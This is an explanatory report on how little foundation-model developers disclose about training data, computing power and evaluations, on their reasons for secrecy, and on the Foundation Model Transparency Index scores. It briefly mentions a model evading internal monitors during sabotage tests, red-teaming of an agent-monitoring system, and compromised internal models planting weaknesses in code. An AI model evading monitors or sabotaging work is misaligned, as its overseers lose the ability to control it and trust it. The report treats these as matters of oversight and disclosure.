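# Transparency deficits in foundation models and the multilateral projects that address them

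## What is hidden about foundation models, and why it is a governance problem

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company or laboratory, called its developer, trains on a broad body of data and that many other people then adapt to their own uses. The models behind Claude, GPT and Gemini are examples. A firm or person who builds a product on someone else's model is a downstream developer. European Union law uses the roughly equivalent terms "general-purpose AI model" for foundation model and "provider" for developer. Transparency means disclosing facts about a model and how it was made. The developers of the leading models disclose rather little about what went into them, and outsiders can seldom check what they report about the models' performance. Since about 2023, governments and researchers have treated this as a problem in its own right, because most other attempts to govern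 AI depend on someone outside the company knowing what it has built.

### From data to product

Training data is the text, images, code and other material a model learns from. Developers copy much of it from the public web with automated programs called crawlers. They add material licensed from publishers, records of their own users' activity, examples written by paid workers, and synthetic data generated by other models. An outsider would want to know where the material came from, whether its owners agreed to its use, how much personal information it contains and what the developer filtered out.

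Computing power is the other main input. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Some regulators use the amount of computing power as a rough proxy for how capable, and therefore how risky, a model is. It also determines how much electricity and water training consumes.

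Pre-training produces a base model with a broad but unfocused grasp of its training data. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that a program can verify. An outsider would ask which abilities the developer deliberately trained for at this stage, what it trained the model to refuse, and whether the model learned from another model's outputs.

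The next area is evaluation, which tests what a model can do or what harm it can cause. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Readers can learn little from a score unless they also know the questions, the settings, the number of attempts and the results that the developer chose to leave out.

A developer may release a model by selling access through an interface that customers' software can call, or by publishing the weights, the numbers set during training. Published weights let anyone run and study the model, but they do not reveal the data used to train it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that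 released weights, data and training code together, which shows that such disclosure is possible.

Other firms then build applications on the model. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists a school tutor, a fraud detector, a bank's internal chatbot and an Icelandic language-preservation project, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders would want to know how many people use a model, where, for what, and what has gone wrong. Sometimes the developer does not know either, because its business customers hold the records.

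### Three deficits

The gaps along this chain fall into three groups: training data, capabilities and evaluation.

Developers often do not disclose what data they trained their models on or what right they had to use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest in a series that scores developers' disclosures, found that eight of the 13 companies it examined disclosed neither the size of their data nor its mix of languages and subjects, gave no outsider access to it, and did not describe it well enough for anyone to rebuild it. Withholding this information can protect legitimate trade secrets, but it can also hide unlicensed copying. It also makes safety harder to audit. Experiments cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats,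 but an auditor who cannot see the data cannot easily tell whether a developer has filtered it.

Capabilities are easier to study once a model is on sale and anyone can try it, but the leading companies also have stronger systems that they keep to themselves, according to the same report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. A faulty or compromised model in that position could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. The public has only scattered information about such use. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to debug the training of new Codex releases, and Anthropic has reported a fourfold average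 productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. These disclosures are informative, but the companies choose what to disclose and when. The paper instead proposes that developers regularly answer set questions, including how long the models work without human steering (seconds, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. California already requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but its law does not specify which facts about that use the summaries must contain.

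The third gap concerns whether outsiders can check reported test results. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, but none adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is the share of a test's questions, or close copies of them, that were already in the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers. Without the training data, or an honest account of it, outsiders cannot work out how much of a score comes from recall, so the data gap makes the evaluation gap worse.

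None of this is the same as interpretability, which is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the survey, distinguished a lack of "algorithmic transparency" from a lack of "institutional transparency", and only the institutional kind is at issue here. A developer could publish every document it trained on and still be unable to explain a particular answer. Equally, a complete account of the computations would not show whether the developer had paid for the documents. Interpretability waits on research, while disclosure mostly waits on a decision. In the 2025 index IBM met every criterion on data, computing power and other inputs, and Midjourney and Mistral met none, a spread that technical difficulty can hardly explain. (IBM probably has less to lose by openness than the companies competing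 for the most capable model.)

Researchers had designed documents for this purpose before the current generation of models. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which accompanies a dataset and records why and how its makers collected it, what it contains and which uses suit it. Later that year Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which describes a model's properties, intended uses, test results and limits. Model cards became common, and developers now often publish long versions called system cards. The format guarantees little about the content. Many companies publish a card or a technical report, yet six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Google and OpenAI, earned no credit for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

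### Why outsiders need to know

Companies in many industries keep secrets, but secrecy about foundation models is a governance problem because products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields depend on a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China. A fault in one model can spread to every product that relies on it. The developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but others mostly do not. They also cannot find out by building a copy, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

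Many parties share the work of governing a technology, and each needs facts to do its part. "If you don't have transparency, regulators can't even pose the right questions," Rishi Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). At least four other groups face the same problem.

Rights holders, such as authors and news publishers, need to know whether a developer used their work before they can license it or object. Although licensing deals have been widely reported, IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to name its licensed sources. An author who suspects unlicensed use has few ways to confirm it without suing. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

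A downstream developer needs to know when the model its product uses changes. If a firm tests a customer-service tool thoroughly and the model's developer then updates the model, the firm's test results may no longer hold. Six of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it hard for customers to be sure which model they are using.

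Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that researchers need to rerun the companies' capability tests. A scientist who gets a lower score than any other developer reported cannot tell whether the prompt differed, the model changed or the original figure was wrong.

Missing disclosure is a problem for regulation when a rule applies only above a certain amount of training computation. Only two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, published that amount, and the models that probably used the most computation come from the developers who disclose least about it. A regulator with legal powers can demand the figure in private, but everyone else has to rely on estimates, including anyone checking whether the regulator is applying its own rule. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of officials caught off guard,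 which is that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models. But the first draft dates from April 2021, well before ChatGPT, so a lack of foresight may explain the omission just as well as a lack of disclosure does.

The public has to form a view on matters such as new data centres and rising electricity prices, but ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models. Meta, however, estimated that training its Llama 4 models emitted 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

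### The comparison with social media

Advocates of disclosure rely heavily on the history of social media, where outsiders went for years without the data they needed to study the platforms. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the companies' secrecy about content moderation and data sharing contributed to two scandals. Hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on Facebook in Myanmar before and during the massacres of 2017, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) claims more cautiously that opacity made it harder for governments and outside researchers to assess harm to users. Researchers still had trouble getting or keeping platform data afterwards, and some of them founded the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, as *Generative AI regulation can learn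 from social media regulation* (2024) recounts. Platforms did slowly begin to publish reports on the content they remove and the government requests they receive, and the EU's Digital Services Act now requires audits.

The cautious version seems right. The history is good evidence that people without data notice harm late, but it is much weaker evidence that disclosure would have prevented the harm. The newer problem is also harder, because a social media company can observe what happens on its own service, while much of what people do with a foundation model happens inside other firms' products. Even a willing developer could therefore report only part of it.

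### Who receives a disclosure, and who can act on it

Foundation model developers can disclose information to four main audiences: the public, downstream developers, regulators and outside evaluators (bodies independent of the developer that test its models or review its evidence). Published information reaches everyone, including rights holders and journalists but also rivals and attackers, so developers put the least detail into it. Downstream developers need practical documents such as change logs, and they have some leverage because they can switch to another provider. Regulators can compel answers where the law allows it. Outside evaluators may see the most sensitive material, though usually under private contracts whose terms the developer can shape.

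Most proposals divide the information among several audiences. Kolt and colleagues would send details of current and upcoming training runs to governments only. Safety test results, accidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to rival developers that contribute reports of their own. They admit that the two categories are hard to separate, since a method for making a model behave well may be both a safety measure and a commercial asset. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements.

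Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* finds that developers increasingly share information in private, and argues that private disclosure cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does. If this trend continues, regulators and evaluators could become well informed while authors, small firms and ordinary users learn nothing new.

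A more basic objection is that disclosure changes nothing unless someone can act on it. Bommasani and colleagues concede that without public pressure or government scrutiny, organisations often continue bad practices even when the public can see them, and that some use openness about small things to deflect attention from large ones. Their index gives a point to a company that admits it does not pay its data workers a living wage. They argue that legislators and regulators need the facts before they can decide what to change. That is reasonable, but it means the value of a disclosure depends on the powers of whoever receives it.

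*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most advanced developers, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential, take expertise to interpret, and come from companies assessing themselves. It calls for independent auditors with secure access to non-public information, and it grades audits on four levels, from those that still rely heavily on what the company provides to those that could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Charnock and colleagues describe a recent exercise that gives an idea of what access can add. David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. No public document would have revealed them, and he could not have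 looked for them without the company's cooperation.

The power to compel disclosure belongs mainly to governments, but few of them have the developers within their borders. In 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models, China 24.2%, and the rest of the world about 11%. Much of the effort to improve transparency has therefore gone through international bodies. In the G7, seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) coordinate policy, with the EU taking part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries that gathers data and sets common policy standards. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 and since merged with the OECD's AI work, brings governments and experts together to work on AI policy. Unlike the European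 Union, which makes law for 27 countries, none of these three bodies can order a company to disclose anything.

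## The GPT-4 report and the reasons developers give for withholding information

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which covers the model's capabilities at length but contains very little about how OpenAI made it.

OpenAI reported GPT-4's performance in detail. It published results for more than thirty school and professional exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom tenth. To check for overlap between training and test data, OpenAI scored each exam a second time without the questions that had appeared in GPT-4's training data and reported the lower of the two scores. It also dropped one benchmark, BIG-bench, after finding that parts of it had accidentally entered the training data.

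The GPT-4 report describes how the model was made in a few lines. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text, using public data and data licensed from third parties, and then refined it with human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, the model's size, the hardware, the amount of training computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. Its explanation, half a sentence long, cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Even the chart showing how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some of which used a ten-thousandth of the computing power or less, omits the actual amount of computation. OpenAI set GPT-4's computation to 1 on the horizontal axis and plotted the other models as fractions of it.

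OpenAI had disclosed much more about its earlier models. *Better language models and their implications*, its February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, came with a paper and some code. OpenAI gave the model's size, 1.5 billion parameters, but released the model only in stages because it feared misuse. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the size (175 billion parameters), the total training computation, the type of chip and a table of five data sources with the share of each. However, OpenAI did not explain where the books in two of those sources, Books1 and Books2, came from.

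Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy about GPT-4 was mainly due to competition, and that safety, the second reason given in the report, would become important later as models grew more capable.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers such risks at length, but its section on data and training gives less detail than the few lines about GPT-4. OpenAI writes that it trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. The section does not give the model's size, the amount of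 computation or the hardware. OpenAI had still named three kinds of data source in the preview card for GPT-5.6, the previous generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a similar layout, with one section on data and training and many on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

OpenAI now publishes more about its training data in a separate summary that EU law requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. The company acknowledges training on the interactions of ChatGPT and Codex users, subject to opt-outs, and on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, is the only outside dataset it names. It gives only the types of websites its own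 crawler visited, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services.

### Competition and copying

There is a reasonable commercial case for secrecy. Much of the cost of a leading model goes into experiments that fail, and a rival who learns the results can avoid that cost. The GPT-4 report, for example, describes how OpenAI trained a series of small models and fitted the equation L(C) = aC^b + c to their results. C is the amount of training computation, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards a lower limit, c, as computation increases. Soon after the full training run began, OpenAI used the fitted curve to predict the final loss accurately. It published the form of the equation but not the values of a, b and c. A competitor with those values, and the data mixture and settings behind them, could plan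 its own run without paying for the small ones. Patents offer little protection because outsiders can seldom tell whether a rival has used a method.

Developers also fear copying by distillation, in which a rival puts many questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The answers teach more when they include the model's intermediate reasoning, so a developer has a good reason to hide that reasoning, even though Wan and colleagues give a point in their index for showing it to users. But the argument does not stretch much further. A distiller needs access to the model, which the developer sells, and gains little from knowing how many chips trained it or which newspapers it learned from. Disclosure could even help a developer that suspects a rival of copying, because it would show where the rival's synthetic data came from. (OpenAI reports that some of its own synthetic data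 comes from third-party models, which it does not name.)

The training recipe only partly overlaps with the facts outsiders need. An author who wants to know whether a book was in the training data doesn't need to know the proportions of the data mixture. A regulator applying a compute threshold needs the total computation used in training, which reveals little about how to use it well. Some serious competitors publish such figures. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed the size of its V3 model (671 billion parameters) and the hardware and computing time used to train it, though it disclosed far less about its data.

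Where a detail is valuable to rivals, a developer can show it in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator, much as drug companies show regulators their manufacturing methods. The EU's template for training-content summaries also allows for trade secrets. OpenAI accepted the principle of confidential access in 2023, when it wrote that it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name them or set a date. Governments have not made such access a condition of release, so developers still largely decide who sees these details before a model goes on sale. The US review that preceded GPT-6 Astra was voluntary, and Europe had no pre-release check, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

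### Misuse and security

Security justifies withholding some kinds of information much better than others. An attacker would benefit from knowing how a developer's filters recognise dangerous requests, which tricks still get past them, how the company protects the model's weights, or what training gave the model a particular harmful skill. The questions in a test of knowledge about pathogens may also be hazardous. But it is hard to see how an attacker would use the number of parameters, the electricity bill, the mix of languages in the training data or the terms of a licence with a publisher.

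The risk of disclosing data sources depends on how much detail is disclosed. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that for about $60 they could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of either of two well-known image datasets. They could identify the domains because the datasets' makers had published the full lists of web addresses, and an attacker could have used the same lists to plant corrupted material where a developer would collect it. A list of only the largest sources helps an attacker much less, since anyone can guess that a language model was trained on Wikipedia, and big publishers rarely let their domains expire.

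OpenAI's own conduct fits poorly with the idea that disclosing a model's size is dangerous. In 2019 it published GPT-2's size but withheld the full model, reasoning that people would need the model itself to misuse it. In 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size. Its Astra card discloses that the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, which must interest an attacker more than a parameter count would.

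A better version of the argument concerns proliferation. If the most capable models can do serious harm, anything that helps a careless or hostile group build one is a security matter, including the training method and the data mixture. This argument is hard to dismiss, but it covers almost exactly the details that a developer would keep from its competitors anyway, so outsiders cannot simply take the developer's word for the danger. Of all the cases for withholding information, this is the one that confidential disclosure suits best. A few government evaluators or vetted specialists can judge whether a detail is as dangerous as the developer believes without revealing it to the people it might help. Each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak, which is a reason to choose them carefully and keep the number small.

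### Legal exposure

OpenAI did not mention legal risk in the GPT-4 report, but it may be the strongest motive for withholding information about data. In an American copyright suit, an author has to show that the defendant copied a particular work. Training happens in private, and a model may never reproduce enough of a book to prove this, so the author's best evidence is often the developer's own description of its data. Publishing a list of training books could therefore expose a developer to statutory damages, which an author can claim without proving any loss. US law sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For half a million books, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion.

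*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how plaintiffs can use a developer's disclosures as evidence. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and their complaint drew on what the company had already made public. A 2021 Anthropic research paper had broken down a training dataset by type and given the share made up of "internet books". Anthropic had later acknowledged training its Claude models on the Pile, a public collection whose makers had publicly listed Books3, a set of pirated books, as a component. Internal records that Anthropic had to hand over during the suit showed much larger downloads from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi.

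In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on books they have legally bought but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The $1.5 billion settlement that followed pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, four times the statutory minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum (AI Law Wiki, *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*). Alsup's successor on the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on 20 July 2026, and several appeals have followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

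A cautious developer could conclude that Anthropic should never have described its data. Meta's record supports a similar conclusion. Its paper on the first LLaMA model, in February 2023, included a table of sources that listed Books3. Authors sued Meta that July and relied on the table. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later the same month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The suit cannot explain that wording, because Meta must have drafted it before the suit was filed, but authors had by then begun suing OpenAI, and Meta's lawyers could presumably foresee a similar suit.

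Until higher courts or legislators settle the law, a developer that discloses its training data invites an expensive lawsuit even if it sincerely believes it acted lawfully, while a silent competitor that did the same thing may escape one. Anthropic's settlement was over how it got the books, which Writer Beware describes as downloading, storing and copying pirated datasets. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that had bought every book could have published the list and defended itself, and a developer's wish to hide unlawful copying deserves no protection. But the settlement sets no precedent for the rest of the industry, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out, and other judges may disagree with Alsup.

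Confidential disclosure to a regulator does little to resolve this. Authors hold the legal claims, and a list they can't see doesn't help them pursue those claims. If the regulator gives them the list, it becomes evidence against the developer. A more promising compromise would let authors look up their own works without requiring the developer to publish the whole dataset. The *Bartz* settlement produced something similar, a searchable list of the books it covered, but only after authors sued.

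### Staff time and the companies that declined

Developers also cite the work that disclosure takes, which is a real burden for a small company. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues asked for answers on 100 points, which a company has to collect from several teams and clear for release. They allowed four weeks, with up to two more on request. After the first scoring, companies corrected or clarified about 19 answers each on average. Some of the information is held by other companies. A developer that rents its computing power, for instance, has to ask the cloud company how much energy a training run used. New models also appear often enough to make answers out of date. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra.

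Of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached, only seven submitted a report, half as many as the year before. Seven others declined: 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wan and colleagues describe three of the reasons they heard, without naming the companies, and none concerned competition, safety or the law. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another considered this type of transparency inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers. A third said its team was too busy.

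The claim about business customers fails because the three highest scorers in the index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Lack of time is more believable, but the companies that declined include some of the richest in the world, while the far smaller Writer and AI21 Labs replied. Lack of time also can't explain why OpenAI, which did submit a report, earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs. Scores in the index range from 14 to 95, so some companies clearly find much fuller disclosure workable.

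The design of the questions can reduce the work of answering them. Wan and colleagues ask only for the five largest sources of each kind of data, and they give credit to a developer that admits it lacks a fact and names who has it. Bernard noted in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (2024) that an earlier version of the index also gave points for a well-explained refusal, in recognition of cost, competition and liability. Answering a regulator in confidence saves less work than one might expect, since the same staff have to find the same facts. One standard form accepted by several governments would spare them from doing it repeatedly. Auditing the answers would take everyone far more time than the questionnaire.

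## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most of the scores quoted so far come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford run with colleagues at Princeton, MIT and Berkeley. For each edition, they check a group of companies against 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and award a point for every yes. The average score was 37 in the first edition (October 2023), 58 in the second (May 2024) and about 41 in the third (December 2025). Stanford's AI institute, HAI, announced the latest result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The lower average is weak evidence that transparency has declined, but some of the details behind it are much stronger evidence.

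### How the researchers score a company

In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, chiefly data and computing power. Another 30 "model" indicators cover its properties, capabilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, which uses the developer forbids and how the developer handles incidents.

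Seven companies answered the questions in their own written reports. The researchers wrote the reports for six others they considered too important to leave out, using the companies' websites, papers, code pages and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 search the same material. Wan and colleagues report that, for each company, the agent found relevant information on an average of 13 indicators that the human searchers had overlooked, and missed information on eight that they had found. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers reviewed everything it found and did all the scoring themselves.

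Two researchers independently scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, making 1,300 decisions each. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most answers earned no point at this stage. Two people awarding points at random, at the average rate before the companies replied (about 31 in 100), would agree 57% of the time. The researchers agreed far more often than that, so the criteria seem reasonably clear.

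The researchers then sent draft scores to every company, including the six that had not filed a report. Two of those six, Anthropic and DeepSeek, replied. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average during this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Small differences in the final ranking therefore mean little. For example, Google finished two points ahead of Amazon, but a little more correspondence could have reversed their order.

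The indicator for data size is a simple example of how the index awards points. A developer earns the point by disclosing the size of the data used to build the model. The notes require a suitable unit, such as tokens or images, a separate figure for each type of material, and a precision of at least one significant figure. The figure must cover only the data the developer trained on, excluding anything it acquired but did not use or kept for testing. The researchers' example answer is three trillion tokens of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio.

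IBM reported training each of its Granite models on 12 trillion tokens, according to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that houses the index. The scorers gave IBM the point because the models it described work with text, so one number was enough. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Writer also earned the point, and the other eight companies did not. IBM had earned the equivalent point the year before by reporting 2.5 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), but the notes at that time did not yet exclude data that a company had acquired and never used.

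When asked for its main sources of licensed data, IBM named OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale. But OpenAI gave no answer and scored zero, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which cites the Associated Press as an example of a source that reportedly licenses data to OpenAI.

### The 2025 results

The average was 40.69, but few companies scored close to it.

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
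|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
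| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

Companies earned about half of the downstream points, slightly less than half of the model points and only about a quarter of the upstream points. They averaged 31% on how they acquire data, 26% on computing power and 15% on the properties of the data, such as its size and languages. IBM alone earned half of all the points awarded for data properties, and IBM and Writer together earned 18 of the 30 awarded for computing power. The only fact about computing power that most companies disclosed was who supplied it, which reveals little when a company supplies its own.

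Twelve of the 13 companies published results on capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk evaluations when they released the model. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, so at least five listed risks without publishing evaluations of them at release. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that companies publish less on risk because good capability results help sell a model, while poor risk results could help someone sue its developer.

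Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million for a Granite model with 8 billion parameters, and Writer gave $7–8 million. Since a leading model costs hundreds of millions, neither figure is much help in estimating what OpenAI or Google spends. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can answer nearly every question about a small text model built for business customers, but it is weaker evidence of what a company competing to build the most capable model could disclose without falling behind its competitors. Even such a company could presumably name its licensed data sources.

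The type of customer a company serves may explain part of the spread in scores. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 23. A bank that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from and enough money at stake to get a reply. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages Granite's data platforms, describes IBM's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". Amazon scored 39, which suggests that selling to businesses doesn't guarantee a high score.

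Five of the scored companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

### Open weights and closed data

The five developers that published their model's weights averaged 50, against 35 for the eight that did not. In all three editions, the top scorer was an open developer and the bottom scorer a closed one. But with only five open developers, IBM's score of 95 raises their average considerably. The median open developer in 2025 scored 32, below the closed developers' median of 37. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged 30.

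A developer that publishes a model's weights must also reveal its size and architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing them. All five open developers earned at least three of the four points for basic information about the model, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. But the weights don't include a list of the training documents, their licences, or the wages of the people who wrote training examples. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat a passage it has memorised, but they can't reconstruct the dataset that way.

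Of the five points for data properties, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one, for stating the size of the dataset, and AI21 Labs earned none. For data acquisition, Meta scored four out of 12, the same as Google, whose model is closed, and Alibaba and DeepSeek scored two, the same as Amazon. IBM was the only company, open or closed, to release code for both training and running its model.

Companies have more commercial reason to release a model's weights than to disclose its training data. Free weights attract users and outside programmers who improve the tools around the model, while a list of training data attracts few customers and, as the *Bartz* case showed, may attract plaintiffs. A company can therefore rationally give away a model worth millions and refuse to name the books it trained on. Writer, by contrast, kept its weights closed but earned every point for computing power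 and seven of the 12 for data acquisition, so a developer can evidently describe its inputs without releasing its weights.

### The apparent decline

Much of the rise from 37 to 58 between the first two editions came from information that companies disclosed at the researchers' request. In 2023 the researchers looked for published information themselves. In 2024 they used the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to file reports, and they counted anything a company disclosed there for the first time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, up from ten, and each provided new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The baseline of 37 may also have been too low, because people searching by hand miss things, as later searches with an AI agent showed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open models, complained at the time that the researchers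 had overlooked facts in published papers.

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by stating that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it trained for in post-training. Others became easier because the researchers now ask for only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports against the new indicators, so the combined effect of these changes is unknown.

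The list of companies also changed, and the effect can be estimated from the published scores. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by about six points. The departure of the other 2024 companies accounts for roughly three more. The largest part of the 17-point fall, between eight and nine points, comes from adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged only 21.5. These companies may well be secretive, but adding them lowered the index's average without making the industry less transparent.

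The researchers' sources of information also changed, as all 14 companies in the 2024 edition filed reports but only seven did in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic stopped filing, and their scores fell by 37 and five points, respectively. Among the seven companies that filed in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, but some individual scores changed much more. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

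So the average can't establish a general decline. Better evidence comes from facts that a company disclosed about its earlier model and withheld about its newer one. Wan and colleagues give several examples from companies that filed reports both times:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its data (1.2 trillion tokens), its training computation (6 × 10²³ operations), its energy use and its carbon emissions in 2024. It gave none of them in 2025.
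- Meta once reported the number and type of chips it used, 16,000 Nvidia A100s. For Llama 4 it gave the type and the total hours but not the number. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, and no list of forbidden model behaviours like the one it had published for Llama 2.
- OpenAI had explained in its GPT-4 system card how it used reviewers and automated systems to catch misuse, and when it warned, suspended or banned users. The card for o3 has much less on enforcement. OpenAI also stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power.
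- Amazon had told customers that it would notify them of new versions and allow them time to switch. In 2025 it replied that it does not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models.

Neither the new indicators nor the new companies can explain these changes. Some matter more than others. OpenAI's use of Azure was already well known, but losing a promise of notice before a model changes could hurt a downstream developer. Mistral's loss of all 15 of its upstream points is harder to interpret. The 2024 edition scored an open model, Mistral 7B, while the 2025 edition scored a closed one. Part of the loss reflects a real change in how the company releases its main model, but the missing report may also have contributed.

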